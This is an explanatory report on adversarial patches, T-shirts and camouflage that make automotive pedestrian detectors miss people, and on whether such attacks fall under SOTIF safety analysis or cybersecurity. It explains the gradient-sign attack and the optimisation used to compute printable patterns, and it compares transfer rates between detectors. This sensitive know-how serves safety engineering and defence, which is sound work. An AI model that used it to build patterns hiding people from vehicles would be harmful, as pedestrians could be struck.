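# Adversarial attacks on pedestrian detection and the automotive safety case

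## Pedestrian detectors, adversarial inputs and the three kinds of automotive risk

Pedestrian detection is the task of locating people in images from a vehicle's cameras. Automatic emergency braking and self-driving systems depend on it. Neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, have largely replaced older methods. Researchers have known since 2013 that deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network produce a wrong output, and they have since designed printed patterns that make a pedestrian detector miss the person wearing them. Makers of automated vehicles have to argue that their products are acceptably safe. Published safety analyses differ on whether that argument must cover these patterns or whether only the manufacturer's cybersecurity work needs to.

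Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h towards a zebra crossing. Its pedestrian detector uses images from a front camera, and the car brakes automatically when the detector reports someone in its path. A woman steps off the kerb wearing a jacket with a bright pattern, about the size of a sheet of paper, printed on the front. A human driver would notice her, but the detector does not detect her, and the car keeps its speed.

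*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test close to this scene. The researchers printed a pattern on A4 paper, fixed it to the chest of a pedestrian who stood still facing the camera, and filmed the approach from 20 metres down to zero. They measured the longest unbroken stretch of video in which the detector did not find the person. They left out greater distances because a miss far away is unlikely to endanger anyone.

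*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) counts pedestrians within 22 metres as near enough to matter for emergency braking from 30 km/h. With fractions rounded up, this distance includes 12 metres of braking on a slippery road (a friction coefficient of 0.3), 4 metres travelled during 0.4 seconds of processing, 4 metres between the rear axle and the front of the car, and a margin of 2 metres. In the street images used in the paper, a standing adult at 22 metres is about 190 pixels tall.

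### From image to brake

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. At the resolution that Feifel and colleagues used, 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, an image contains about 6.3 million numbers. The first and largest part of the detector, the backbone, turns them into maps of learned features. Smaller parts, called heads, then estimate from those features where the centre of a person might be, how tall the person is, and how far to correct the position. The detector outputs a list of rectangles, known as bounding boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

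The raw list usually contains several overlapping boxes for the same person. A clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes its close neighbours. The last step is the threshold. If c is the threshold and p(R) the score of box R, the detector reports only the boxes with

p(R) > c.

Testers grade a detector by comparing each box it reports with one that a human drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and commonly count the person as found when this ratio exceeds 0.5. A person without a matching box is a false negative, or miss, and a box without a matching person is a false positive. Feifel and colleagues single out false positives unrelated to any pedestrian, which they call ghost detections, because these disturb driving most.

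Lowering the threshold c makes a detector miss fewer pedestrians but report more ghosts, meaning pedestrians who do not exist. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) illustrates this with two well-known detectors on traffic scenes. YOLOv5 missed pedestrians at a threshold of 80% that it found at 50%. Faster R-CNN had already found the real pedestrian at 80%, along with a ghost scored at 89%, and lowering the threshold only added a second ghost. Feifel and colleagues studied the same trade-off in 44 detectors they had trained. For each detector, they looked for the highest threshold at which it missed as few nearby pedestrians as it could. At that setting, even the best detector produced about one ghost for every two images. Seven of the 44 still missed someone nearby at a threshold of 0.01, though none missed more than one of the 348 nearby pedestrians (0.29%).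 As far as anyone knows, none of these images contained a hostile pattern, so a manufacturer has to choose a threshold for a detector that makes mistakes even without an attack.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) warns against reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the box holds a person. The paper, by engineers at the supplier Bosch, notes that networks are typically poorly calibrated and that the usual way of computing such scores assumes a fixed set of classes, whereas anything can appear on a road. A low score on the woman in the jacket therefore doesn't measure how likely the crossing is to be empty.

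Several stages lie between the boxes and the brakes. A tracker links boxes from successive frames into a moving object and typically bridges short gaps. Prediction software estimates where the object will go, a planner works out speed and path, and a controller turns the plan into brake pressure. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) explain in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that a single missed frame may delay braking for an instant, which the car can make up for by braking harder a moment later, whereas a miss that persists during the approach can use up the distance in which any braking would help. At 30 km/h a car covers 8.3 metres in a second, so a one-second miss uses up more than a third of the 22 metres. On their account, the effect of errors depends on their pattern over time, for example the total time for which the detector loses an obstacle while the car closes in on it.

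### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often only slightly, so that a network gives a wrong output. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the standard definition, in which the altered input has to stay within a small region around the original. Adapted to the crossing, it reads as follows. Let x be the image with the woman in it, and let s(x) be the highest score among the boxes that match her, with s(x) > c. An adversarial example is an image x + δ such that

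‖δ‖ ≤ ε and s(x + δ) ≤ c.

The first condition bounds the size of the change δ. In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The second condition requires every box on the woman to score at or below the threshold, so the detector reports none of them.

A model much simpler than a detector makes it easier to see why a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose that the "person" score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, that each weight is either +0.5 or −0.5, and that a positive score means "person". For a certain image, the score is +3. An attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each shift lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so all 1,000 lower it by 5, from +3 to −2. If the model converts scores to confidences with the usual logistic function, the confidence in "person" falls from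 95% to 12%. On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which a person would hardly notice.

The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For weights w and a change η, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

If each element of the perturbation η can be at most ε in size, the most damaging perturbation changes every input by ε in whichever direction worsens the score. The score then moves by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Because this total grows with n even when ε stays the same, it can be large for images, which have many inputs.

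Random changes of the same size have much less effect. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of the 1,000 shifts, most would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.16 instead of 5. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave little protection against adversarial examples. Their original network misread 89.4% of these examples. Networks trained on noisy images misread 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, while training on adversarial examples reduced the figure to 17.9%. So a manufacturer that has shown its detector can tolerate sensor noise has learned little about what a deliberate attacker can do.

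Real networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are nonetheless close enough to linear around any given image, partly because designers prefer components that are easy to train. From this they derived a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method. It calculates in which direction each pixel would have to move to increase the network's error, and moves all of them that way by ε:

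η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the error measure that training tries to reduce. With ε at 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, they changed the label that a large image classifier gave to a photograph.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly how networks behave along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crosses many separate linear pieces, and the attack's directions cross more of them than random directions do. This contradicts the assumption, used to explain the attack, that the network is linear near the image, although the attack still works. Two points from the 1,000-input example also hold without that assumption. Many small changes can add up when someone coordinates them, and the worst direction can be far worse than a typical one.

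### Digital files, printed patterns and what the attacker knows

The calculation so far describes a digital attack, in which the attacker edits the numbers after the camera has recorded them. In a car this would require access to the data stream between camera and computer, and someone with that access would have simpler ways to cause a crash. A physical attack instead changes the scene that the camera records. The main example is an adversarial patch, such as the printed pattern on the woman's jacket. The bound is now on the area changed, so the pattern can be as garish as the attacker likes but covers only part of the picture. The attacker optimises the pattern over many images before it is printed.

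*AdROD* (2026), a proposal for hardening driving perception, assumes that an attacker can fix patterns to a person, vehicle or sign, project them onto it, or place them nearby, but cannot tamper with the digital image stream or alter every pixel at will. These limits make the attack harder, and so do physical conditions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a physical pattern has to survive changes in distance, viewing angle and lighting as well as the limits of the camera. It adds that detectors are harder targets than image classifiers because the attacker has to defeat many boxes at different scales. Yan and Yin tabulate 50 classical attack methods, most of them purely digital by design, and mark only two as physical. Still, the literature review in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*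 (2026) concludes that posters, patches and altered signs can reliably cause misclassification or steering errors under varying viewpoints and lighting.

An attacker can also target more than one stage of the detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan and Hu (2026) design a pattern that simultaneously lowers the confidence score, shifts the box away from the person and disrupts non-maximum suppression. They reason that if an attack targets only one stage, the others can compensate.

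Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. Studies define that effect differently. In *AdROD*, an attack succeeds if no box overlaps the target, if the box fits badly, or if the detector gives the target the wrong class. Labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist therefore counts as a success, although a car would presumably brake for a cyclist too. The A4 test counted only time without any detection, which is more relevant to braking.

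Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's design and training data. This is a strong assumption, which NIST justifies as a way to test a system against the worst adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Recent black-box techniques need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also avoid querying the target by training a substitute network, computing an adversarial example for it, and trying that example on the target. This often works because different networks tend to share weaknesses. It looks like the most practical way to fool a production car, since a carmaker is unlikely to publish its network and the car does not show its confidence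 scores to outsiders.

### One missed pedestrian, three causes

Automotive engineers divide the work of preventing accidents by cause, and the crossing can serve for each.

Suppose first that the woman wears a plain coat and a memory fault makes the camera repeat an old image in which the crossing is empty. ISO 26262 covers this case. It is the standard for functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The camera no longer does what its specification requires, and typical remedies are self-tests that detect the frozen image, a second channel, and a rule for what the car does once the camera has been found unreliable.

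On another evening the camera works perfectly, but the sun is low behind the woman and she appears as a dark shape against the glare. The detector gives her a score of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, so it outputs no box. Every chip and line of code is working as built, but the system is not good enough for this scene. Such failures fall under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), whose governing standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard calls this kind of shortcoming a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, as when designers choose too short a detection range for the roads on which the car will drive, or in performance, as when the detector finds too few of the people within range. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that ISO 26262 does not yet sufficiently cover such weaknesses in AI components, while SOTIF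 explicitly includes them.

If somebody designed the jacket's pattern to defeat the detector, the cause is an adversary, and the risk falls under a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity engineering. Security engineers assess who might want to attack, by what path, and how hard the attack would be. They do this through a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the counterpart of the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) used in functional safety.

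The jacket fits this third category less neatly than a hacked software update would, because nobody has broken into the car. No message on its internal network is false, and the camera has accurately recorded the scene. As with the low sun, the hardware and code are sound, but a real person scores below the detection threshold. The difference is that someone intended the jacket to lower the score, and that may not have been the woman wearing it, who could have bought it because she liked it.

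### The SOTIF chain

ISO 21448 includes a causal model, and much of the dispute is about whether an attack can be its first step. For the low sun, the steps are as follows.

1. The *triggering condition* is the circumstance in the scene that sets things off. Here it is the sun behind a pedestrian, at an angle that washes out the contrast.
2. It activates a *functional insufficiency* that was in the detector all along. Perhaps the training images contained few people against the light.
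3. The detector then shows an *output insufficiency*: for a number of frames it returns no box for the woman.
4. If the miss lasts, the vehicle shows *hazardous behaviour*. It fails to brake.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima stress that hazardous behaviour, here a failure to brake, causes harm only under further conditions, most obviously that somebody is in the way, and that a driver or another road user may still prevent the collision. The detector's insufficiency exists before low sun triggers it and has no consequences on cloudy days, so engineers can either improve the detector or keep the car from driving itself when the sun is low.

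Abrecht and colleagues apply the same chain to an attack. In their example, an adversarial patch in the scene is the triggering condition, the traffic sign detector misses a stop sign, and the vehicle may not stop. They trace the insufficiency to brittleness, meaning that a change to the input can greatly alter the output even when it leaves the input's meaning intact. They list adversarial examples among the possible causes of this effect, along with illumination, weather and sensor noise. In the pedestrian case, the printed jacket and the low sun would both trigger this weakness.

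### The safety case, and where the pattern belongs

All this work has to end in a safety case that somebody can check. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes it similarly, as the justification for bringing a vehicle to market. For the car at the crossing, the top claim might be that its automatic braking poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in town at up to 30 km/h. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the detector loses a pedestrian within 22 metres for longer than half a second in at most a given share of approaches. Test drives, simulations and analyses of the network would supply the evidence. The case would also list its assumptions, such as the weather and road types for which the results hold.

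The first readers of a safety case are the manufacturer's own safety engineers and the managers who release the vehicle, but outside readers are becoming more important. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation follows a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative, in a summary recorded for the forum's March session on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, said the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A guidance document on the structure of safety cases, listed for the forum's November session, is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection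 bodies apply the rules consistently (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An official who reads such a case has to judge whether the argument has left something out, rather than simply look up whether the car passed a standard pedestrian test.

One view is that an adversarial pattern printed on a jacket is a triggering condition, like low sun, because it acts through the same weakness in the detector and leads to the same failure to brake. The available defences support this view. Passwords, encryption and signed software do nothing against a printed jacket. A different training set, a more robust network or a second type of sensor may help, and these are the responsibility of the people who build and validate the detector. NIST describes an inherent trade-off between robustness to attack and accuracy, so hardening the network at a security team's request could change the miss rates in ordinary driving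 on which the safety case depends.

The other answer is that the pattern is a threat, and that safety methods cannot handle threats. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. Threats also do not fit the method, because a SOTIF analysis has to estimate how likely a triggering condition is to cause harm. Analysts can do this for low sun from latitude, street direction and weather records, but they have no such records for people who want to make a car run someone over. The number of such people may be close to zero for years and jump in the week after somebody posts a printable file, and an attacker can choose the crossing where the detector is weakest. A claim that the detector fails once in so many thousand approaches then becomes meaningless, because the approaches are no longer a sample of ordinary traffic. The question is unsettled. Yan and Yin's survey introduces adversarial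 examples as a security risk and later devotes a section to their relationship with SOTIF.

The choice affects what the safety case must contain. If the pattern is a triggering condition, the safety case needs evidence about patterns, and a car without that evidence is not ready for sale. If it is a threat, the safety engineers may state the assumption that nobody has tampered with the scene and refer the reader to the security file. That is defensible as long as the security file covers the pattern. But security engineers who take "attack" to mean an intrusion into the vehicle's electronics could just as reasonably leave the jacket to the safety engineers.

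## Printed patterns that hide a person from a detector

Whether a safety case needs evidence about hostile patterns depends partly on how well they work. Researchers have tested such patterns on people since 2019, but the work started two years earlier with a pattern that could not be worn. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Metzen, Kumar and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Freiburg attacked networks that assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. One attacker they considered would hide all pedestrians to deceive an emergency braking system.

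One attack uses a universal perturbation, a single layer of faint noise that an attacker can add to any image, including images recorded later. To compute it, researchers took a network's output on Cityscapes, a collection of street images taken from a car, and removed the pedestrians by giving each person pixel the label of the nearest non-person pixel. They then adjusted the noise over many images at once until the network's output came close to the edited versions.

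On 500 images not used to compute the noise, 92% of the pixels that the network had labelled as person changed to another class, and 86% of the other pixels kept the intended label. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 10 of 255 steps, which people notice only on close inspection. With a limit of 5 steps it hid 81% of the pedestrian pixels, and with a limit of 2 steps it hid 34%. Because these figures are shares of pixels, a pedestrian who is 92% hidden may still leave a fragment that later software could use. The same noise hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels in CamVid, a different set of street images.

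The team also tried a second network, PSPNet, with noise meant to make it output the same street scene for any image. The noise ruined PSPNet's output but largely failed to produce the attacker's scene. Overlap with the correct labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, while overlap with the attacker's scene was only 9.5%. Metzen and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not directly allow a physical attack, because the attacker needs precise control of the digital image.

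### A cardboard patch and how to compute it

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, printed an adversarial pattern on cardboard about 40 cm square, for a person to hold in front of the body. They attacked YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO family of detectors, which predict all their bounding boxes in a single pass over the image.

In the digital test, they pasted the pattern onto pedestrians in the Inria collection of photographs. YOLOv2 still found 26% of the people it had found before. It found 87% with a square of random noise in the same place, so covering part of the body explains only a small part of the loss. They gave no success rate for the printed patch, only video footage in which it seemed to work quite well. Keeping the patch in the right position mattered, and the patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which first proposes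 regions and then classifies them.

Most later work uses variations of the same procedure. The network stays fixed while an optimiser changes the colours of the pattern. Let P be the pattern, I a photograph of a person, and R(I, P, θ) the same photograph with the pattern on that person under conditions θ, such as a certain distance, angle and brightness. In outline, the optimiser looks for the P that minimises

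average of s(R(I, P, θ)) over I and θ, plus α·N(P) + β·V(P).

Here, s is the highest score among the boxes on the person, N measures how far the pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce, and V measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ. The weights α and β set how much the penalties N and V count.

The first term has to lower the score of every box on the person. Wu, Lim and colleagues explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) that a detector produces hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidates. If a pattern lowers the best candidate's score from 0.9 to 0.2 but a neighbouring box still scores 0.85, non-maximum suppression keeps the neighbour and the person is still detected.

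The pattern's effectiveness also depends on which score the optimiser lowers. YOLOv2 gives each box one score for whether it contains an object and another for the object's class. When Thys and colleagues lowered only the class score, the detector still found 78% of the people. Lowering the object score reduced this to 26%. In one run that lowered the product of the two scores, the pattern came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues thought such a pattern was less likely to work on networks that had not been trained to recognise teddy bears.

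The average over θ is needed because the attacker does not control the conditions. A pattern computed for one photograph can depend on the exact pixels it covers, and half a step forward or a passing cloud can change those pixels. The optimiser therefore works on many photographs, randomly rotating, resizing, brightening or darkening the pattern, and keeps only what helps on average. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

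The penalty N discourages colours that a screen can display but ink cannot reproduce. Without it, the optimiser may rely on a colour that prints duller, and the detector's score for the person then rises again. The penalty V favours smooth colour transitions over noise, because a camera blurs fine speckle and, at a distance, several printed dots merge into one pixel.

### From cardboard to cloth

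Unlike cardboard, a shirt wrinkles as its wearer walks. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues put a pattern made with the method of Thys and colleagues on a T-shirt, and YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of the video frames. To measure how cloth deforms, they filmed people walking in shirts printed with a checkerboard and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then included these deformations among the conditions θ when computing their own pattern. They also replaced the printability penalty with a formula, fitted to printed samples, that predicts how each screen colour will look on the shirt.

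In digital tests, the pattern succeeded in 74% of frames against YOLOv2 and 61% against Faster R-CNN. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found a person in ordinary clothes. Without the cloth deformations, the success rates fell to 48% and 34%. Real T-shirts succeeded in 57% of frames against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN. Against YOLOv2, the shirt did better indoors (64%) than outdoors (47%).

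The T-shirt worked well up to an angle of about 20 degrees and a distance of 4 metres. At 30 degrees the success rate dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The success rate was only 32% for a seated wearer, because sitting covers part of the shirt. Busy backgrounds reduced the success rate less, and the shirt still worked in 54% of frames at a crossroads with traffic and a crowd.

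These limits are severe for the woman at the zebra crossing. She is walking across the car's path, so the camera sees mostly her side, and a pattern on her chest is far outside the 20 degrees. The car also needs to detect her at about 22 metres, so a pattern that starts to work at 4 metres would work too late. Xu and colleagues filmed with a phone and shrank the video to 416 by 416 pixels, and a car's camera may resolve more, so the distances do not transfer exactly. However, in the street images that Feifel and colleagues used, an adult at 22 metres is about 190 pixels tall. An A4 sheet on the chest would cover roughly 23 by 32 pixels, which leaves little room for detail.

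Whether a pattern hides its wearer also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. Xu and colleagues set it at 0.7, so a wearer with a score of 0.6 counted as hidden. A car with a threshold of 0.5 would have detected that person.

Wu and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Facebook AI, tested shirts in the same year and got a similar figure. They photographed a person in various patterned shirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. With the best shirts, YOLOv2 drew no box on the wearer in about half of the photographs.

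The two teams disagree, however, about whether simulating folds in cloth helps. Wu and colleagues found that a pattern trained on simulated folds did worse, on flat posters as well as on shirts, and they suspect that the extra variation made the optimisation too hard. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues took their folds from film of real shirts, while Wu and colleagues used random crumpling.

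Wu and colleagues used paper dolls to find out why printed patterns are weaker than digital ones. They printed photographs of people, laid printed patterns on top and photographed the result. This removed the effects of cloth, posture and weather, yet the patterns did only slightly better than full-size posters outdoors. The researchers concluded that most of the loss arises in the camera, through pixelation, compression and automatic image processing. If so, results obtained with a phone may not hold for an automotive camera, which processes images differently and could make the patterns either more or less effective.

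Wu and colleagues also turned one of their posters upside down. It had the same colours and shapes and covered the same part of the body, but it performed poorly. They took this as a sign that the patterns exploit something specialised that the detector has learned, rather than a general weakness to busy textures. This casts some doubt on the view that an adversarial jacket and low sun trigger the same insufficiency. Both make the detector miss a pedestrian, but engineers could improve it against glare and odd clothing and still leave it just as vulnerable to a computed pattern.

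*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which also attacked YOLOv2 and accounted for wrinkles, viewing angle and occlusion, reports the highest early success rates. The rate was 86.56% in digital tests. In physical tests it was up to 100% for a person standing still and 77% for a moving one, a drop that matters for traffic.

### When the attacker does not know the network

All of these headline rates come from white-box attacks, whereas an attacker on the road would probably depend on transfer from a substitute network. When Xu and colleagues computed a pattern for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN and tested it digitally on the other, it succeeded in only 10 to 13% of frames. A pattern computed for both reached 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns computed for a single detector. Computing a pattern for several networks helps only if the network in the car resembles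 one of them.

Wu and colleagues seem to contradict this. They pasted patterns onto people in photographs and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines, over all thresholds, how many people a detector finds and how many of its boxes are wrong.

| Pattern on the person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey rectangle | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
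| Computed for YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Computed for YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Computed for Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

The pattern computed for YOLOv2 damaged Faster R-CNN slightly more than the pattern computed for Faster R-CNN did. The Faster R-CNN pattern transferred less well to the YOLO detectors, especially YOLOv3. Part of every drop comes from covering the torso, and a plain grey rectangle lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 32 points. This should interest safety engineers regardless of how they view the threat of attacks, because pedestrians carry parcels and portfolios that can also cover the torso.

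Average precision overstates how well the attacks would transfer at a crossing, because the score also falls when a detector splits a person into several fragments. This often happened with the shirts, and a car would presumably brake for a fragment. When Wu and colleagues counted as successes only the photographs in which the detector drew no box on any part of the wearer, the shirts made for YOLOv2 did not transfer well to other detectors. The two papers therefore largely agree about real cloth.

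Newer work shows that how well a pattern transfers depends on how closely the two networks are related. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterns against pedestrian detectors on images from roadside cameras. A pattern computed for YOLOv5 succeeded in 87% of cases against YOLOv2, a much older network of the same family, but patterns computed for YOLO networks succeeded in only 4 to 30% of cases against Faster R-CNN. YOLO patterns succeeded in 16 to 62% of cases against Deformable DETR, which is built on the transformer, a network design that relates distant parts of an image to each other. Patterns computed for Deformable DETR succeeded in 74 to 75% of cases against the YOLO networks.

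*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* has results more favourable to the attacker. It reports that its pattern, which attacks several stages of the detector together, transfers strongly from YOLO networks to Faster R-CNN and vice versa. Both the type of attack and the test images (the Inria and COCO photographs) differ from those in *AdvSerial*, and either difference could explain the disagreement. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested only detectors in the YOLO family and found that average precision was about 37% lower with its patterns than with reference patterns.

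Patterns that were not computed for a detector give the weakest results. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches lowered the score of YOLOv11, a recent YOLO model, only from 45.7 to 41.5 on general objects. Patches and image noise together lowered it to 25.5, but the comparison has no figure for noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the drop.

Two recent methods are meant to reduce dependence on a substitute network. One of them, from *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), learns the pattern in the physical world instead of on a computer. A pattern learned and applied this way against Faster R-CNN changed the confidence of other detectors by 52.4% on average, compared with 39.1% for one learned and applied digitally. However, a detector's confidence can change without the detector missing the person.

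*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that requires the detector's confidence scores but no access to its internals. Yan and Yin call such attacks score-based. The attack suppressed detections of various objects in 77.5% of cases on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer detector. Score-based attacks are better suited to an online service that returns its scores than to a car, unless the attacker can take the car's computer apart.

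The older success rates therefore apply only in narrow conditions. The T-shirt's 57% is the rate for an attacker who has a copy of YOLOv2 and faces a system that runs it, and no carmaker is likely to rely on YOLOv2 today. A better estimate for that shirt against an unrelated network is 10 to 13%, and printing would probably lower it further.

Secrecy gives a manufacturer little protection, however. Wu and colleagues retrained YOLOv2 from scratch, and the pattern computed for the original network lowered the retrained network's average precision from 62.7 to 7.5. A supplier that trains a well-known public design on its own data may therefore be vulnerable to an attacker who guesses the design, even if the network's weights stay secret.

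### Clothing since 2022

The first shirts worked only from a narrow range of viewing angles. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, describe the drops in success as catastrophic when the camera moves to the side. They designed a texture that covers a whole garment, so that some of it faces the camera from every direction. They made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from cloth printed with this texture and reported that these could hide the wearer from a detector at several viewing angles.

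Later garments have improved on this. *AdvTiles* (2026) assembles camouflage from small tiles that an optimiser adjusts together. In physical tests from all around the wearer, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while the success rate of an earlier adversarial camouflage varied widely with the angle. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, which is useful for a safety case because it suggests that people wearing it are not an unrecognised hazard of the same kind.

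Success rates against Faster R-CNN have risen as well. Xu and colleagues achieved 47% with a T-shirt in 2019. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 96% with a set of clothes, and more than 64% against each of nine versions of the detector with added defences. The tests used different scenes and equipment, so the 47% and 96% figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the T-shirt would have worked poorly on the woman crossing the road sideways, and a full outfit would work much better.

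Printed clothing can also evade detectors that use thermal images. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that clothes tested by five volunteers, with a pattern designed for both visible and thermal images, evaded several detectors that combine the two, at various distances and angles. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list two further attacks on infrared pedestrian detection, one of which also works on visible images. Their survey discusses these attacks in the context of driving, but the clothing tests measured detection, not how a vehicle responded.

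### Several cameras and a map from above

Many current systems combine images from several cameras around the car into a bird's-eye view, a map of features seen from above, and locate objects in three dimensions on that map rather than looking for people in each image separately. To hide a person from these systems, a pattern made for a single image must still work after this conversion.

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial camouflage on a car, mainly against BEVFormer, a widely used BEV-based network. In simulation, BEVFormer's average precision for the car with normal paint was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Older attacks had little effect. Five camouflages designed for ordinary single-image detectors lowered the score to between 0.559 and 0.593, and a small patch lowered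 it to 0.601.

Their own camouflage, which attacks the map instead of the final detection scores, lowered it to 0.191. They compared the map with and without the target car and concentrated the attack on the region where the two differ, about 3% of the area. When they attacked the whole map, the effect almost disappeared (0.612) because the rest of the scene swamped the signal.

For the physical test, they covered a full-size Audi with the printed camouflage and recorded it with six cameras. The attack succeeded if a network detected the car with normal paint but not with the camouflage. The success rate was 49.6% for the BEVFormer version they had used to compute the pattern and averaged 51% for three other networks, with a range of 42% to 64%. Unlike the early shirts, the camouflage therefore worked about as well, on average, against networks that had not been used to compute it. However,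 all four were bird's-eye-view networks, and one of the other three was a smaller BEVFormer.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to pedestrians. Nobody appears to have published the same test with a person as the target, and in the Audi pictures the networks still detected pedestrians nearby. A person takes up much less of the map than a car, so there are fewer features to attack, but also fewer to detect the person from. Small patches failed, but clothes cover most of a body, as the camouflage covered most of the car.

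*SABER* (2025) summarises earlier studies of pixel and patch attacks, which found that using a bird's-eye view and several successive frames generally improves robustness. Its own attack leaves the target unaltered and places objects designed for the attack in the surroundings. According to Gupta and Passerone, this consistently degraded several bird's-eye-view detectors and showed that they rely too heavily on context. A manufacturer can therefore reasonably claim that multi-camera perception defeats many older patterns, but it would need its own tests on people before claiming more.

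### A surveillance problem on the road

Most of the work on hiding people is about surveillance. Thys and colleagues imagined a burglar walking past a security camera, and Xu and colleagues were also motivated by surveillance. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) treats the patches and T-shirts as a branch of that field. The images reflect this focus. The T-shirt's training videos came from three indoor scenes and one outdoor scene, *AdvSerial* used fixed infrastructure cameras, and the Inria and COCO collections contain ordinary photographs.

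A security camera typically looks down from a fixed position. A car's front camera is closer to chest height and moves towards the person, so the pattern starts tiny in the image, grows quickly and may blur. Metzen and colleagues used images from a car, and Lyu and colleagues imitated a car's cameras, but nobody wore a pattern in either experiment. The A4 test, with its approach from 20 metres, is more relevant to a braking system, although its pedestrian stood still and faced the camera.

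Someone who wears a pattern to hide from a security camera benefits if it works, but hiding from a car may get the wearer run over, so a rational attacker would rather put the pattern on or beside someone else. The 2023 survey describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that can sit anywhere in an image and make a detector miss every object in it, though that attack was digital.

People might also wear such clothes to avoid surveillance, then cross a road with no intention of deceiving a car. Security engineers ask who would want to attack, but that question has no good answer in this case. The wearer seems more like an unusual pedestrian, whom a SOTIF analysis would have to consider.

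The success rates that Xu and colleagues report are shares of frames, so they also don't measure how the misses are spread over time. Suppose that a detector misses the woman in 57% of frames while a car covers the last 22 metres at 30 km/h, which takes 2.6 seconds. If the misses alternate with detections, a tracker may bridge the gaps, and the car then brakes almost as usual. If the misses are consecutive, the detector fails to see her for 1.5 seconds, in which the car travels 12.5 metres.

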